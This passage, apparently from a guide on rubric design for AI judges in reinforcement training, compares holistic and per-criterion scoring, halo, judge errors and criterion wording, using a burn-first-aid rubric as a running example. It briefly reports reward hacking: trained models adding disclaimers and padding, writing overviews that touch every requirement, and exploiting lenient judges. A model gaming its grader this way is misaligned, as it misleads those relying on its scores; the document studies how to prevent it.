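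A generic absence criterion can still fail if it gives the judge no standard to apply. Aich and colleagues consider "all facts are true" defective when the rubric doesn't say which claims to check, what source to check them against, or how to settle a conflict. The judge will pass any false claim it can't identify as false. If the rubric includes a reference, such as a page of clinical guidance, the judge can compare the response with it, which is easier but misses any falsehood the reference doesn't address.

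### A coverage check on the burn rubric

Aich and colleagues describe a simple check for missing criteria. A reviewer lists what the task requires, including anything the answer must not do and any quality this kind of answer obviously needs, then marks each requirement that no criterion covers. For the burn rubric, the list can come from the statement of purpose near the start of this section and the six objectives used above.

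| Requirement | Criterion in the rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the burn cooled | Advises cool running water (3) | None |
| Says when home treatment is not enough | Says when to see a doctor (2) | None |
| Keeps the reader from harmful remedies | Warns against ice (2) | Partly covered; see below |
| Says nothing false about burns | None | Add: "Contradicts the attached first-aid guidance" (−2) |
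| Leaves out what the reader doesn't need | None | Add: "Includes material that does not help someone treat a mild burn" (−1) |
| Can be followed by a layperson | Uses clear language (1) | None |

The rubric only partly covers harmful remedies because it mentions ice but not butter. A third new criterion, "recommends a harmful remedy", would close that gap, but an answer that recommends butter would then lose points twice for the same sentence. The comparison with the guidance can also catch harmful remedies if the guidance lists remedies to avoid. A clinician should decide whether a good answer must also say how long to cool the burn or how to cover it, and any such requirement has to be on the list for the check to test it.

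Before the change, all of the rubric's weight was on presence criteria. Now 3 of the 11 points, or 27%, depend on avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Nobody has established what the right share is.

A last test is to ask whether a poor answer could get full marks, as Aich and colleagues do for rubrics that are easy to exploit. Answer A from the worked example met all four original criteria. If it also included the sentence recommending butter and three paragraphs on the history of burn treatment, it would still get 8 out of 8 under the old rubric. Under the new one, it would get 8 out of 11, provided that the judge noticed both faults.

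With the two additions, the rubric divides its weight exactly as the simulated experts did, and its representativeness rises from 0.85 to 1. But coverage alone does not determine what training will reinforce. As in the worked example, answer A still has the highest score of the four after a penalty of 2 for the butter sentence.

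## Choosing between one overall score and separate criterion scores

Under the burn rubric, a program adds up separate verdicts, so an answer that recommends butter can still come first. An examiner who gave the whole answer one mark might not let sound advice about water, ice and doctors outweigh one harmful sentence.

Suppose a judge reads the same rubric but gives each answer a single score out of 10: 3 for A because of the butter, 6 for B, 5 for C and 2 for D. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so A's advantage is −0.6 and training discourages it. The designer doesn't have to work out how large the penalty for the butter should be. But training also discourages A's advice about water, and a designer who sees only the 3 can't tell what the judge objected to.

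### Three ways to mark an essay

Examiners adopted holistic scoring largely because it is quick, which made schemes such as Devon's, with four marks per essay, practical. Analytic scales such as Diederich's take longer because the reader makes eight decisions about each essay instead of one, but they give students feedback that an overall mark can't.

Richard Lloyd-Jones and colleagues developed a third method, primary-trait scoring, in the 1970s for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils can do. They reasoned that writing serves a purpose, so examiners should judge a letter meant to persuade mainly on whether it would persuade. Unlike a mark for general quality, the score then shows whether pupils can do that kind of writing. However, each task needs its own scoring guide. Task-specific rubrics in AI training follow the same idea, but they usually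 list several criteria, while primary-trait scoring concentrates on one.

Overall scores tend to be slightly more reliable than separate ones. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) analysed marks from 80 trained raters who had all scored the same 140 essays, almost all by Asian learners of English. Each rater gave an overall score and then scored ten aspects, such as accuracy, logicality and involvement. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.297 for the overall score and 0.172 to 0.278 for the ten aspects. Among the 12 most consistent raters, it was 0.579 for the overall score and 0.409 to 0.542 for the aspects.

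The 80 raters agreed only slightly more on the overall score than on the separate aspects, and they agreed little on either. These figures also compare the overall score with one aspect at a time. An average over ten aspects could be steadier than any single aspect if a rater's errors on the ten were reasonably independent.

It is harder to establish whether separate scores have diagnostic value. When Bannò and colleagues asked language models only for an overall score, that score still correlated strongly with the human scores for separate aspects. A judge's "logicality" scores can therefore agree with human scores even if they only reflect general proficiency. To identify relative strengths and weaknesses, the researchers compared each aspect score with the same learner's average. On several aspects, the models found relative weaknesses better than a single human rater did, while the human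 raters were better at finding relative strengths. The separate scores thus contained some diagnostic information that ordinary correlations would not have revealed.

### Halo and what it does to a sum

The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented halo in 1920, in ratings of people rather than essays. Correlated scores don't prove that the rater caused the correlation. A student who reads a lot may organise essays well and also have a large vocabulary, so fair scores for organisation and vocabulary would be correlated. Researchers call this correlation "true halo" and any extra correlation that the rater adds "illusory halo".

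Emily Lai, Edward Wolfe and Daisy Vickers tried to separate illusory halo from true halo in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (2015). Four groups of raters each scored a set of expository essays on a single criterion, another group scored all the criteria, and another gave overall scores. Raters with only one criterion had no other score to influence them. The group that scored everything showed illusory halo, and the analytic scores contained at best two distinguishable factors. However, the design detects only the influence of one score on another. A rater with a single criterion still reads the whole essay, and a general impression of it can affect the score.

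Halo matters for a summed reward because it weakens the main statistical advantage of having several criteria, which is that independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a judge scores $m$ criteria with errors of equal size, and the average correlation between the errors on any two criteria is $\rho$. Averaging the $m$ scores then reduces error only as much as averaging

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

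independent scores would. With five criteria and no halo, $m_{\text{eff}}$ is 5. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.7, and at 1 the five scores are one score written down five times.

Training can make this worse. If the shared impression comes from a confident tone, a model can raise its score on every criterion by sounding confident.

The order of scoring could also add halo. In the data Bannò and colleagues used, raters gave the overall score first, as instructed, so they had already committed to a general impression when they scored the ten aspects. Some of the correlation between their overall and separate scores may come from this order. An AI judge that writes an overall verdict before its criterion scores is in a similar position, because it generates each part of its reply based partly on the earlier parts.

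### What the labels "holistic" and "analytic" bundle together

The two labels run together three choices that the designer of an AI rubric can make separately.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the judge reads | No criteria, generic ones or task-specific ones; a reference answer or none; the whole list or one criterion per call |
| What the judge outputs | One score, or a verdict on each criterion |
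| Who combines the parts | The judge, while forming its overall score, or a program with fixed weights |

Yuan et al. and Mahmoud et al. both gave their judges a full list of criteria, but only Mahmoud et al. asked for a separate verdict on each criterion and used a program to combine them. Most of the studies below change more than one of these choices at once, which limits what they can show about any single choice.

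### Agreement with human markers

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open models score three public collections of essays. They used two prompts for each collection. The short one gave only the scale and, for analytic scoring, the names of the traits, while the long one added the full descriptions of the score levels. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Llama 3.1 70B did best:

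| Essays | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full rubric text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, American pupils | Overall quality | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS, learners of English | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

Full rubric text helped all five models with overall scoring. When the models scored criteria separately, the full text lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons (five models, two collections), raised it slightly in two and left it unchanged in one. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits place competing demands on the model.

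The gap between the rows is weaker evidence than the gap between the columns because the three collections have different writers, raters and scales, and the 0.601 and the 0.235 come from different essays. The ELLIPSE results also vary widely by criterion. With the short prompt, the model reached 0.566 on cohesion, above its 0.533 for overall quality on ASAP. It reached only about 0.2 on grammar and on conventions, where it scored essays about one point lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale.

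Kappa counts that steady harshness as disagreement, although it mostly cancels out in group-based training. A loss of spread is more worrying, because a judge that bunches its scores gives more answers the same mark, and ties provide no training signal about which answer is better. The human grammar scores had a standard deviation of 0.69, while the judge's had 0.54, which fell to 0.37 when it was given the full rubric.

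A measure based on ranking avoids the problem with harshness. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of answers. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judged essays from three tasks and a set of answers to detailed instructions.

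On the essays, neither format was better for every task. For an argumentative task, GPT-4o reached 0.437 on the overall score and 0.452 to 0.497 on four of five separate criteria, with a separate call for each criterion. On two tasks based on a source text, it did better on the overall score (0.695 and 0.629) than on any separate criterion (at most 0.673 and 0.610). Huynh and colleagues point out that the overall scoring guide for the argumentative task was much more complicated, with many sub-criteria to weigh at once. Separate scoring may therefore help more when the guide is complicated. That is a reasonable guess from three tasks, but the overall and separate human scores came from different datasets whose criteria don't fully match.

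The instruction-following material allows a cleaner comparison because the same experts gave every answer an overall score and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.536 on the overall score, 0.464 on the questions when each was asked in a separate call, and 0.167 when all were asked in one call. Llama's figures were 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166. Both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" in the single call. The difference between 0.536 and 0.464 is hard to interpret because the overall score uses a five-point scale and the questions have yes-or-no answers. The 0.464 and 0.167 figures, however, are based on the same questions and human answers, and the difference between them was statistically significant.

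Huynh and colleagues also tried adding three scored essays (one good, one middling, one poor) and some context to the separate calls. This raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria. Agreement on word choice, for instance, rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's results were mixed, and examples made almost no difference to either model on the separate instruction-following questions. The instruction-following examples probably helped so little because they came with different questions from the ones the judge had to answer, whereas the essay examples had the same task and scoring rubric as the essay under review.

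In their results for the first source-based task, GPT-4o's agreement was lowest on the third criterion, language, whether it scored all four criteria in one call or each in a separate call. In one call, agreement fell from 0.696 on the first criterion to 0.595 on the third, then rose to 0.652 on the fourth. In separate calls, where scoring order plays no part, it was 0.673 on the first and 0.627 on the third. Language seems harder for GPT-4o to score wherever it appears in the list, so the drop may be mostly due to the criterion itself, although scoring all four together roughly doubled it.

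### One call or one call per criterion

Using a separate call for each criterion is like giving each human rater only one thing to score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether this reduces halo, using practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which examiners score on five competencies. Sunkavalli first fitted a statistical model that accounts for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then measured halo as the average correlation between competencies in the part of the scores that the model did not explain.

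Among six cheaper judges, the median halo was 0.31 when one call returned all five scores and 0.16 when each competency had its own call. Separate calls lowered it for five of the six. If we treat the leftovers as pure error, the formula above implies that five scores from a single call reduce error about as well as 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls about as well as 3.0. Some of the remaining correlation could be real structure in the essays, or a general impression that the judge forms again in each call. Sunkavalli ran this test after the planned analyses and labels it exploratory. Lower halo also doesn't imply higher accuracy, because a judge that guessed at random would have no halo.

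Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that AI judges have more halo than trained human raters, and calls the question unresolved. The planned comparison suggested that the judges had more, but it compared their scores on Brazilian essays with human scores on American ones. When the judges scored two sets of the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set, where the two raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The measure was also unstable, since the same human raters had a halo between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calculation left the judges out.

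Two larger comparisons of accuracy disagree. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected real model answers to complicated instructions, along with criteria that people had written or checked, and asked judges whether each answer met each criterion. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that weren't.

| Judge | Whole list, no reasoning | Whole list, with reasoning | One criterion, no reasoning | One criterion, with reasoning |
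|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |

Showing judges one criterion at a time added 7 to 12 points, and having them write a rationale before the verdict added another 7 to 9. Judges also agreed more with one another. On a separate benchmark, three judges' scores for the same model ranged from 55% to 80% when they read whole lists of criteria without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they took one criterion at a time and reasoned first.

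Pan and colleagues' test probably exaggerates the advantage of judging criteria separately. They had four models judge whole lists and kept only the criteria on which the models did not all agree, so the test consists of cases where judging the whole list had already proved unreliable. For the easier part of the test, they treated as correct the label that the same four models agreed on when judging each criterion separately. Both steps favour a judge that works on one criterion at a time. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160.

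*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used newer judges and did not select for disputed cases. Three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each made about 5,000 judgments on nine sets of human-labelled material, once with the whole rubric and once with a single criterion per call. Of the 27 comparisons, one for each model on each set, 16 showed the two formats to be equivalent to within five points, and in 7 the data were inconclusive.

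The remaining four comparisons showed a clear difference, two in each direction. Reading the whole rubric helped Luna and Gemini by about six points on the ELLIPSE essays. Taking one criterion at a time helped Luna by 5.3 points on answers to questions from an internet forum and Gemini by 4.5 points on assistant replies. Only the ELLIPSE differences remained significant after the main test was corrected for the number of comparisons. On the two sets that most resemble training rubrics, chemistry answers and HealthBench replies with yes-or-no criteria, the two methods were equivalent in all six comparisons. The chemistry answers had about seven criteria each, but the HealthBench replies had only two on average, so the HealthBench results provide little evidence about long lists.

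The most likely explanation for the disagreement is both the selected test cases and the age of the judges. The 2026 models reason before they answer and may be better than GPT-4o at keeping several questions separate. Nobody has tested this directly, and Pan and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy in both formats without closing the gap between them.

Two formats can be equally accurate and still produce different verdicts. Switching format changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Fewer changed (14%, 7% and 12%, respectively) when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the material. The format therefore affects which answers get credit, so changing it halfway through a training run changes the reward.

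Using separate calls also raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests in the one-criterion format but paid 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. In both formats, most of the money goes to the reasoning and explanation that the judge writes for each criterion. Their prompts put the criterion before the answer, so Luna's provider could rarely reuse the answer's text between calls at the lower price for cached input. Putting the question and answer first and the criterion last should reduce the extra cost further.

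### Models trained on overall and separate scores

A rubric designer wants to know whether training on the scores produces a better model, and agreement with human labels is only indirect evidence of that. Gunjal and colleagues, whose bicarbonate rubric appeared in the first section, varied what the judge read across a series of training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

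| What the judge read besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A task-specific rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A task-specific rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' own rubric for the question | 34.8% |

In every row, the judge gave one overall score from 1 to 10. The 12-point gap between the top row and the best one is therefore not evidence for rubrics over holistic scoring, though it is often cited that way. The gain came from giving the judge something specific to read. A reference answer alone supplied nearly eight of the 12 points, and a rubric written without a reference supplied about the same. The best result needed both, with the rubric based on the reference answer.

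Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on a sum of separate criterion scores. The judge gave a yes or no on each criterion of the same task-specific rubrics, and a program added the results with fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Models trained this way beat the untrained model and its instruction-tuned version, but models trained on the judge's overall score did best. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weighted sums offer more control but may be "brittle", and they leave the choice to the practitioner. Of the evidence here, this comparison comes closest to directly testing whether the judge or a program should combine the criteria, but it depends on one set of hand-picked weights. Other weights might have done better, a question for the section on weighting.

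The generic rubric that Gunjal and colleagues tested did worse. Its criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, had equal weights, and a program added up the verdicts. The researchers attribute the poor result to the rubric leaving out what each question required. The fair comparison is with the task-specific rubrics whose verdicts a program also added up, because the generic rubric differs from their best method both in its criteria and in having a program combine the verdicts.

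Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the results. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the main evaluation, so a model that had learned to score well with that judge would have looked better than it was. The evaluation also scored answers on HealthBench's own criteria, so it could miss faults those criteria don't cover, like the padding and false claims that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

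The task-specific rubrics helped weak judges most. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the training with judges of different sizes, the resulting models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with a rubric and between 0.220 and 0.254 without one. The biggest improvement, 0.047, came with the seven-billion-parameter judge. Small judges need a list of what a good answer to a medical question should contain, much of which a strong judge can infer without a rubric.

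Separate scores did better in a study from Apple, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a large model write a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 real user requests. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored every answer on each requirement separately, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. If a short program could check a requirement, such as the presence of a keyword, they included its result in the average. They then used a weighted average over the checklist to choose the better of two answers, and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those preferences with direct preference optimisation.

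Viswanathan and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of using the same judge. In one, the judge gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 attempts. In the other, it rated each answer on four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
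|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed criteria | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Task-specific checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model's answers meet explicit requirements, and the other two benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. Training on the overall score alone made the model worse on all four benchmarks. Training on the checklist improved it on all four, though training on the four fixed criteria gave a higher score on AlpacaEval. Training with a reward model (another name for a preference model) also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval, with a score of 41.5, but lowered the IFEval score to 76.0.

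In one example, the judge scored two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", one correct and the other a jumble of several languages. Asked only for an overall score, it gave both 100 out of 100. With a checklist asking whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, the same judge gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0.

Viswanathan and colleagues gave their overall-score judge no checklist, so their results don't show that separate scores are better than an overall score from a judge that has read the same checklist. The checklist method also used the checking programs, and two of the benchmarks reward exactly what a checklist of requirements would teach. The results do agree with those of Gunjal and colleagues that a judge given nothing specific to grade against provides a poor training signal.

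Viswanathan and colleagues also found that a list of separate criteria can easily miss whether a response does what the user asked. In early trials, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, and such an overview can touch on every requirement. They added one holistic item to each analytic checklist, at the maximum weight, to check whether the response directly addressed the request without excessive or off-topic material and in a fitting tone.

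### Which format suits which task

The evidence most clearly supports giving the judge a task-specific rubric when its scores are used for training, based on a reference answer if one exists. This holds whether the judge gives one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. An overall score without a rubric takes little effort and may be enough for a rough ranking of finished systems. As a training signal, however, it did worst in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and did harm in those of Viswanathan and colleagues.

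Whether the judge or a program should combine the criteria depends on how the parts of an answer interact. One overall score suits tasks such as writing a short story, where a single fault can ruin an otherwise good answer or where, as Sadler argued, good answers are good in different ways. The judge has to be strong enough to weigh the criteria sensibly, because nobody can inspect how it did so. Its scores also have to differ between answers. If the judge gives all 16 answers to a question a 7, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

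Separate verdicts suit questions whose requirements someone can list in advance, such as the dose of a drug or the format of a report. They let the designer change a weight without judging everything again, and see what training is exploiting. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace the rise in disclaimers and the stagnation on absence criteria only because their judge returned a verdict on each criterion. With one overall score, they would have seen only that the score was rising. The evidence on accuracy is too thin and too mixed to override that advantage, so separate verdicts are the safer default for most factual tasks. They don't solve the butter problem, which the designer has to handle through the weights.

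A designer using a recent reasoning model can reasonably start by sending the whole rubric in one call. A separate call for each criterion is worth paying for when the judge is older or smaller, when the list is long, or when verdicts on different criteria are suspiciously correlated. The burn rubric has six criteria, so a training run with a million answers would need six million calls instead of one million. On the chemistry answers, which had about seven criteria each, Rao and Callison-Burch paid 2.3 times as much to have Luna judge each criterion separately. The cost for the burn rubric might therefore roughly double.

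A small trial can show whether one overall score or separate criterion scores work better for a particular judge. The designer takes a few dozen questions, has the model to be trained write a group of answers to each, and scores every group in both formats. The designer then compares the order and spacing of the scores within each group, since only these affect training. Where the two formats rank a group differently, someone who knows the subject should read the answers and decide which ranking is right.

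## Wording the criteria and the scale

When a judge scores criteria separately, it has to decide from a line or two of text whether an answer meets each one. The criterion "Says when to see a doctor" is ambiguous if an answer ends with "see a doctor if you are worried". One judge will give credit for that, and another will look for a specific sign, such as a burn on the face. If the wording leaves the choice to the judge, training rewards whatever the judge happens to accept.

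### What makes a criterion checkable

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave the native speakers who wrote their rubrics a set of rules. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) contains much the same advice.

Each criterion should be atomic, which *From Structure to Validity* (2026) defines as "containing exactly one independently fail-able requirement". Suppose a criterion requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first American president and to mention that he served two terms. An answer might do only one of these, which a yes-or-no verdict can't record, so the writer should split the criterion in two.

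Each criterion should also state its target explicitly, as in "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital of Canada". The writer should decide whether an answer must state the target or may imply it. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, labels every criterion to show which applies. Abdoli and colleagues found that all five of their AI judges struggled most with criteria that depend on what a native speaker would understand without being told.

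A criterion should supply any knowledge that the judge needs but may lack. If any of three Nobel laureates would be a correct answer, the criterion should name all three. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts verified each fact against the source file while writing the rubric, so the judges never had to see the file. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a test of this approach on exam questions. When the rubric contained the official answer, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. But if the rubric's writer gets a fact wrong, every judge will enforce the mistake.

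The right degree of specificity is harder to state as a rule. Aich and colleagues count a word like "clear" or "professional" as a defect unless the rubric anchors it with a list of required elements, a threshold, an example or a decision rule. They also count a criterion as defective if it is stricter than the task, for example if it requires a particular software library when several would work. In a rubric for advice on burns, the criterion "says to cool the burn for exactly 20 minutes" would fail an answer that says "at least 20 minutes", which is no worse.

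Even experts write criteria that are too rigid or too subjective. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five language models to check 1,135 physician-written criteria for defects. At least three of the five models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong objective, 16.4% as subjective and 11.3% as bundling several requirements. These figures are rough because the models often flagged different criteria.

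Few experiments have tested rules for wording rubrics. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, credits atomic and self-contained criteria for the substantial agreement among its three judges. When one judge graded the same answers five times, it reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of criteria. However, the study did not include a badly worded rubric for comparison, and a judge can be consistently wrong.

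### How human raters read level descriptions

Vague wording is an old problem in essay marking, and it is common in level descriptions. The College Board rubric separates 3 points from 4 partly by whether a student explains the evidence consistently, so examiners have to decide how much explanation counts as consistent.

*Raters' perceptions of rating scales criteria* (Heidari, Ghanbari and Abbasi, 2022) asked nine experienced university teachers to think aloud while marking English essays, once with a holistic scale and once with an analytic one. Three of them didn't use the scales' components at all. With the holistic scale, two others chose a score from their general impression and only then read the level description to check it. Only three of the nine had ever attended a workshop on marking. Nine teachers are too few to show how common these habits are, but their scores alone would not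 have revealed that they were using the same scale differently.

Testing organisations deal with this by training raters on sample essays. The raters mark the samples, compare their marks with the official scores and discuss the differences. A sample can show where "consistently" begins, which another adverb can't do. The essay-scoring guides that Huynh and colleagues used each came with 10 to 18 sample essays.

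An AI judge's prompt can include such scored samples. When Huynh and colleagues cut the number of samples to three, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on the overall score fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one task and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on a third. Only the samples for the first two tasks had included explanations of their scores. They suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores, though the third task's guide was also the only one written for a single task.

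Marked examples don't replace the rubric. In a bioinformatics course described in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), AI graders were too generous when they had only marked examples and did best when they had both examples and a rubric.

The gains from examples can also be small. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a model check students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. Five marked examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 of the 819 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on marked answers reached 86.8%. Such training is closer to what human raters go through, but it requires many human verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch also balance the examples between passes and fails so that the judge doesn't infer that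 most answers pass.

### Where AI judges give credit wrongly

The largest collection of judging errors comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose medical and scientific training runs appeared in earlier sections. They gathered 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three models on the reference panel marked it as unmet. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining the judge's error without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into types.

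- Partly met compound criteria made up 36.0%. In nearly all of these, the criterion joined two or more requirements and the judge accepted an answer that left one out. In the rest, the answer listed too few items.
- Unstated content treated as stated made up 34.6%. About half the time the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. Otherwise the claim was there, but a required reason, contrast or qualification was missing.
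- Matches at the wrong level of detail made up 29.4%. Usually the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. Less often, the judge accepted a related concept as if it were the required one.

The most common error was to count a criterion as met when only some of its parts were, even though the judging prompt explicitly required all of them. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. A writer who wants to require every item should avoid those words.

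GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training judges, produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. The mix also hardly changed between medicine and science or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from basic limits of checking answers against rubrics, not from the weaknesses of one model. The mix could also be similar because both judges used the same rubrics and prompt, and the same models classified their errors.

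The percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how many of the criteria were compound, so the percentages don't show that compound criteria are more error-prone than simple ones.

They measured error rates separately, before any training, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific questions. In the table below, "agreement" is the share of verdicts that matched the panel's majority, and "wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge gave credit and the panel didn't.

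| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
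| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Every judge gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. The imbalance was greatest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly withheld credit in only 1% of medical verdicts. Agreement alone doesn't show this imbalance, which matters because training can exploit undeserved credit.

### Rewriting the burn criteria

The burn rubric is vulnerable to all three errors. Suppose a clinician has added a requirement to cover the burn, and the writer has combined it with the criterion about water. The third column lists answers that a judge might wrongly credit.

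| Error | Criterion | Answer | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound | Advises cooling the burn under running water and covering it | "Hold the burn under cool running water." | (1) Tells the reader to cool the burn under running water. (2) Tells the reader to cover the burn after cooling it. |
| Unstated content treated as stated | Warns against ice | "Use cool water, not very cold water." | States that the reader should not put ice on the burn. Advice about the temperature of the water does not count. |
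| Wrong level of detail | Says when to see a doctor | "See a doctor if you are worried." | Names at least one of these signs that a burn needs medical care: it is larger than the person's hand, it is on the face, or the skin is white or charred. General advice to seek help does not count. |

Two of the rewrites name the near miss that the judge would otherwise accept, which works like a decision rule in the College Board's guide. The clinician should supply the list of signs and confirm that an answer needs to mention ice. If advice to use cool water protects the reader just as well, the judge's lenient reading was right and the criterion was too strict.

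Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rewriting criteria reduces the errors. The closest experiment is in Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which identified the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, while rewriting the same number of randomly chosen other parts had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical answers and chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

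Claude never saw the human scores while rewriting, so it may have settled each ambiguity in a way that the other models could follow but the experts had not intended. Someone who knows what the rubric is for should make those decisions, and the designer should compare the judge's new verdicts with people's verdicts, not just with other judges'.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded levels

A yes-or-no criterion has only one boundary to define, compared with four for a five-level scale. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), even experts had difficulty applying five levels to some criteria, so the developers of the Salamandra language models used yes or no for those. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Jeong in which essay raters were more consistent with a yes-or-no scale, apparently because it was less mentally demanding.

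AI judges also seem to do better with yes-or-no criteria, but the figures are easy to misread. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and AI judges rose by about 20 percentage points when the scale went from three levels to two. Some of that increase is automatic, because two raters who would have chosen neighbouring levels now often choose the same one. In *Autorubric*, a judge matched the reference label exactly on 87% of verdicts about factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but on only 38 to 58% of verdicts about four graded qualities such as helpfulness. However, it was within one level on 85 to 93% of the graded verdicts, and those qualities may have been harder to judge than factual accuracy on any scale.

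If a quality needs levels, a short scale is a reasonable choice. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that AI judges agreed best with people on the 0 to 5 scale. Even on that scale, the judges' scores were much less reliable than people's for the quality of summaries (0.57 against 0.93), but about as reliable for the toxicity of a text.

Yes-or-no verdicts discard differences that training could use. If every answer in a group meets the criterion "names at least one warning sign", they all get the same verdict, even if one names five. A designer can recover some of the difference by adding a second criterion, "names at least three warning signs". The two criteria overlap on purpose, and each still has only one threshold. The designer should first decide whether naming three signs helps the reader more than naming one.

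### Judges that respond to the numbering or the wording

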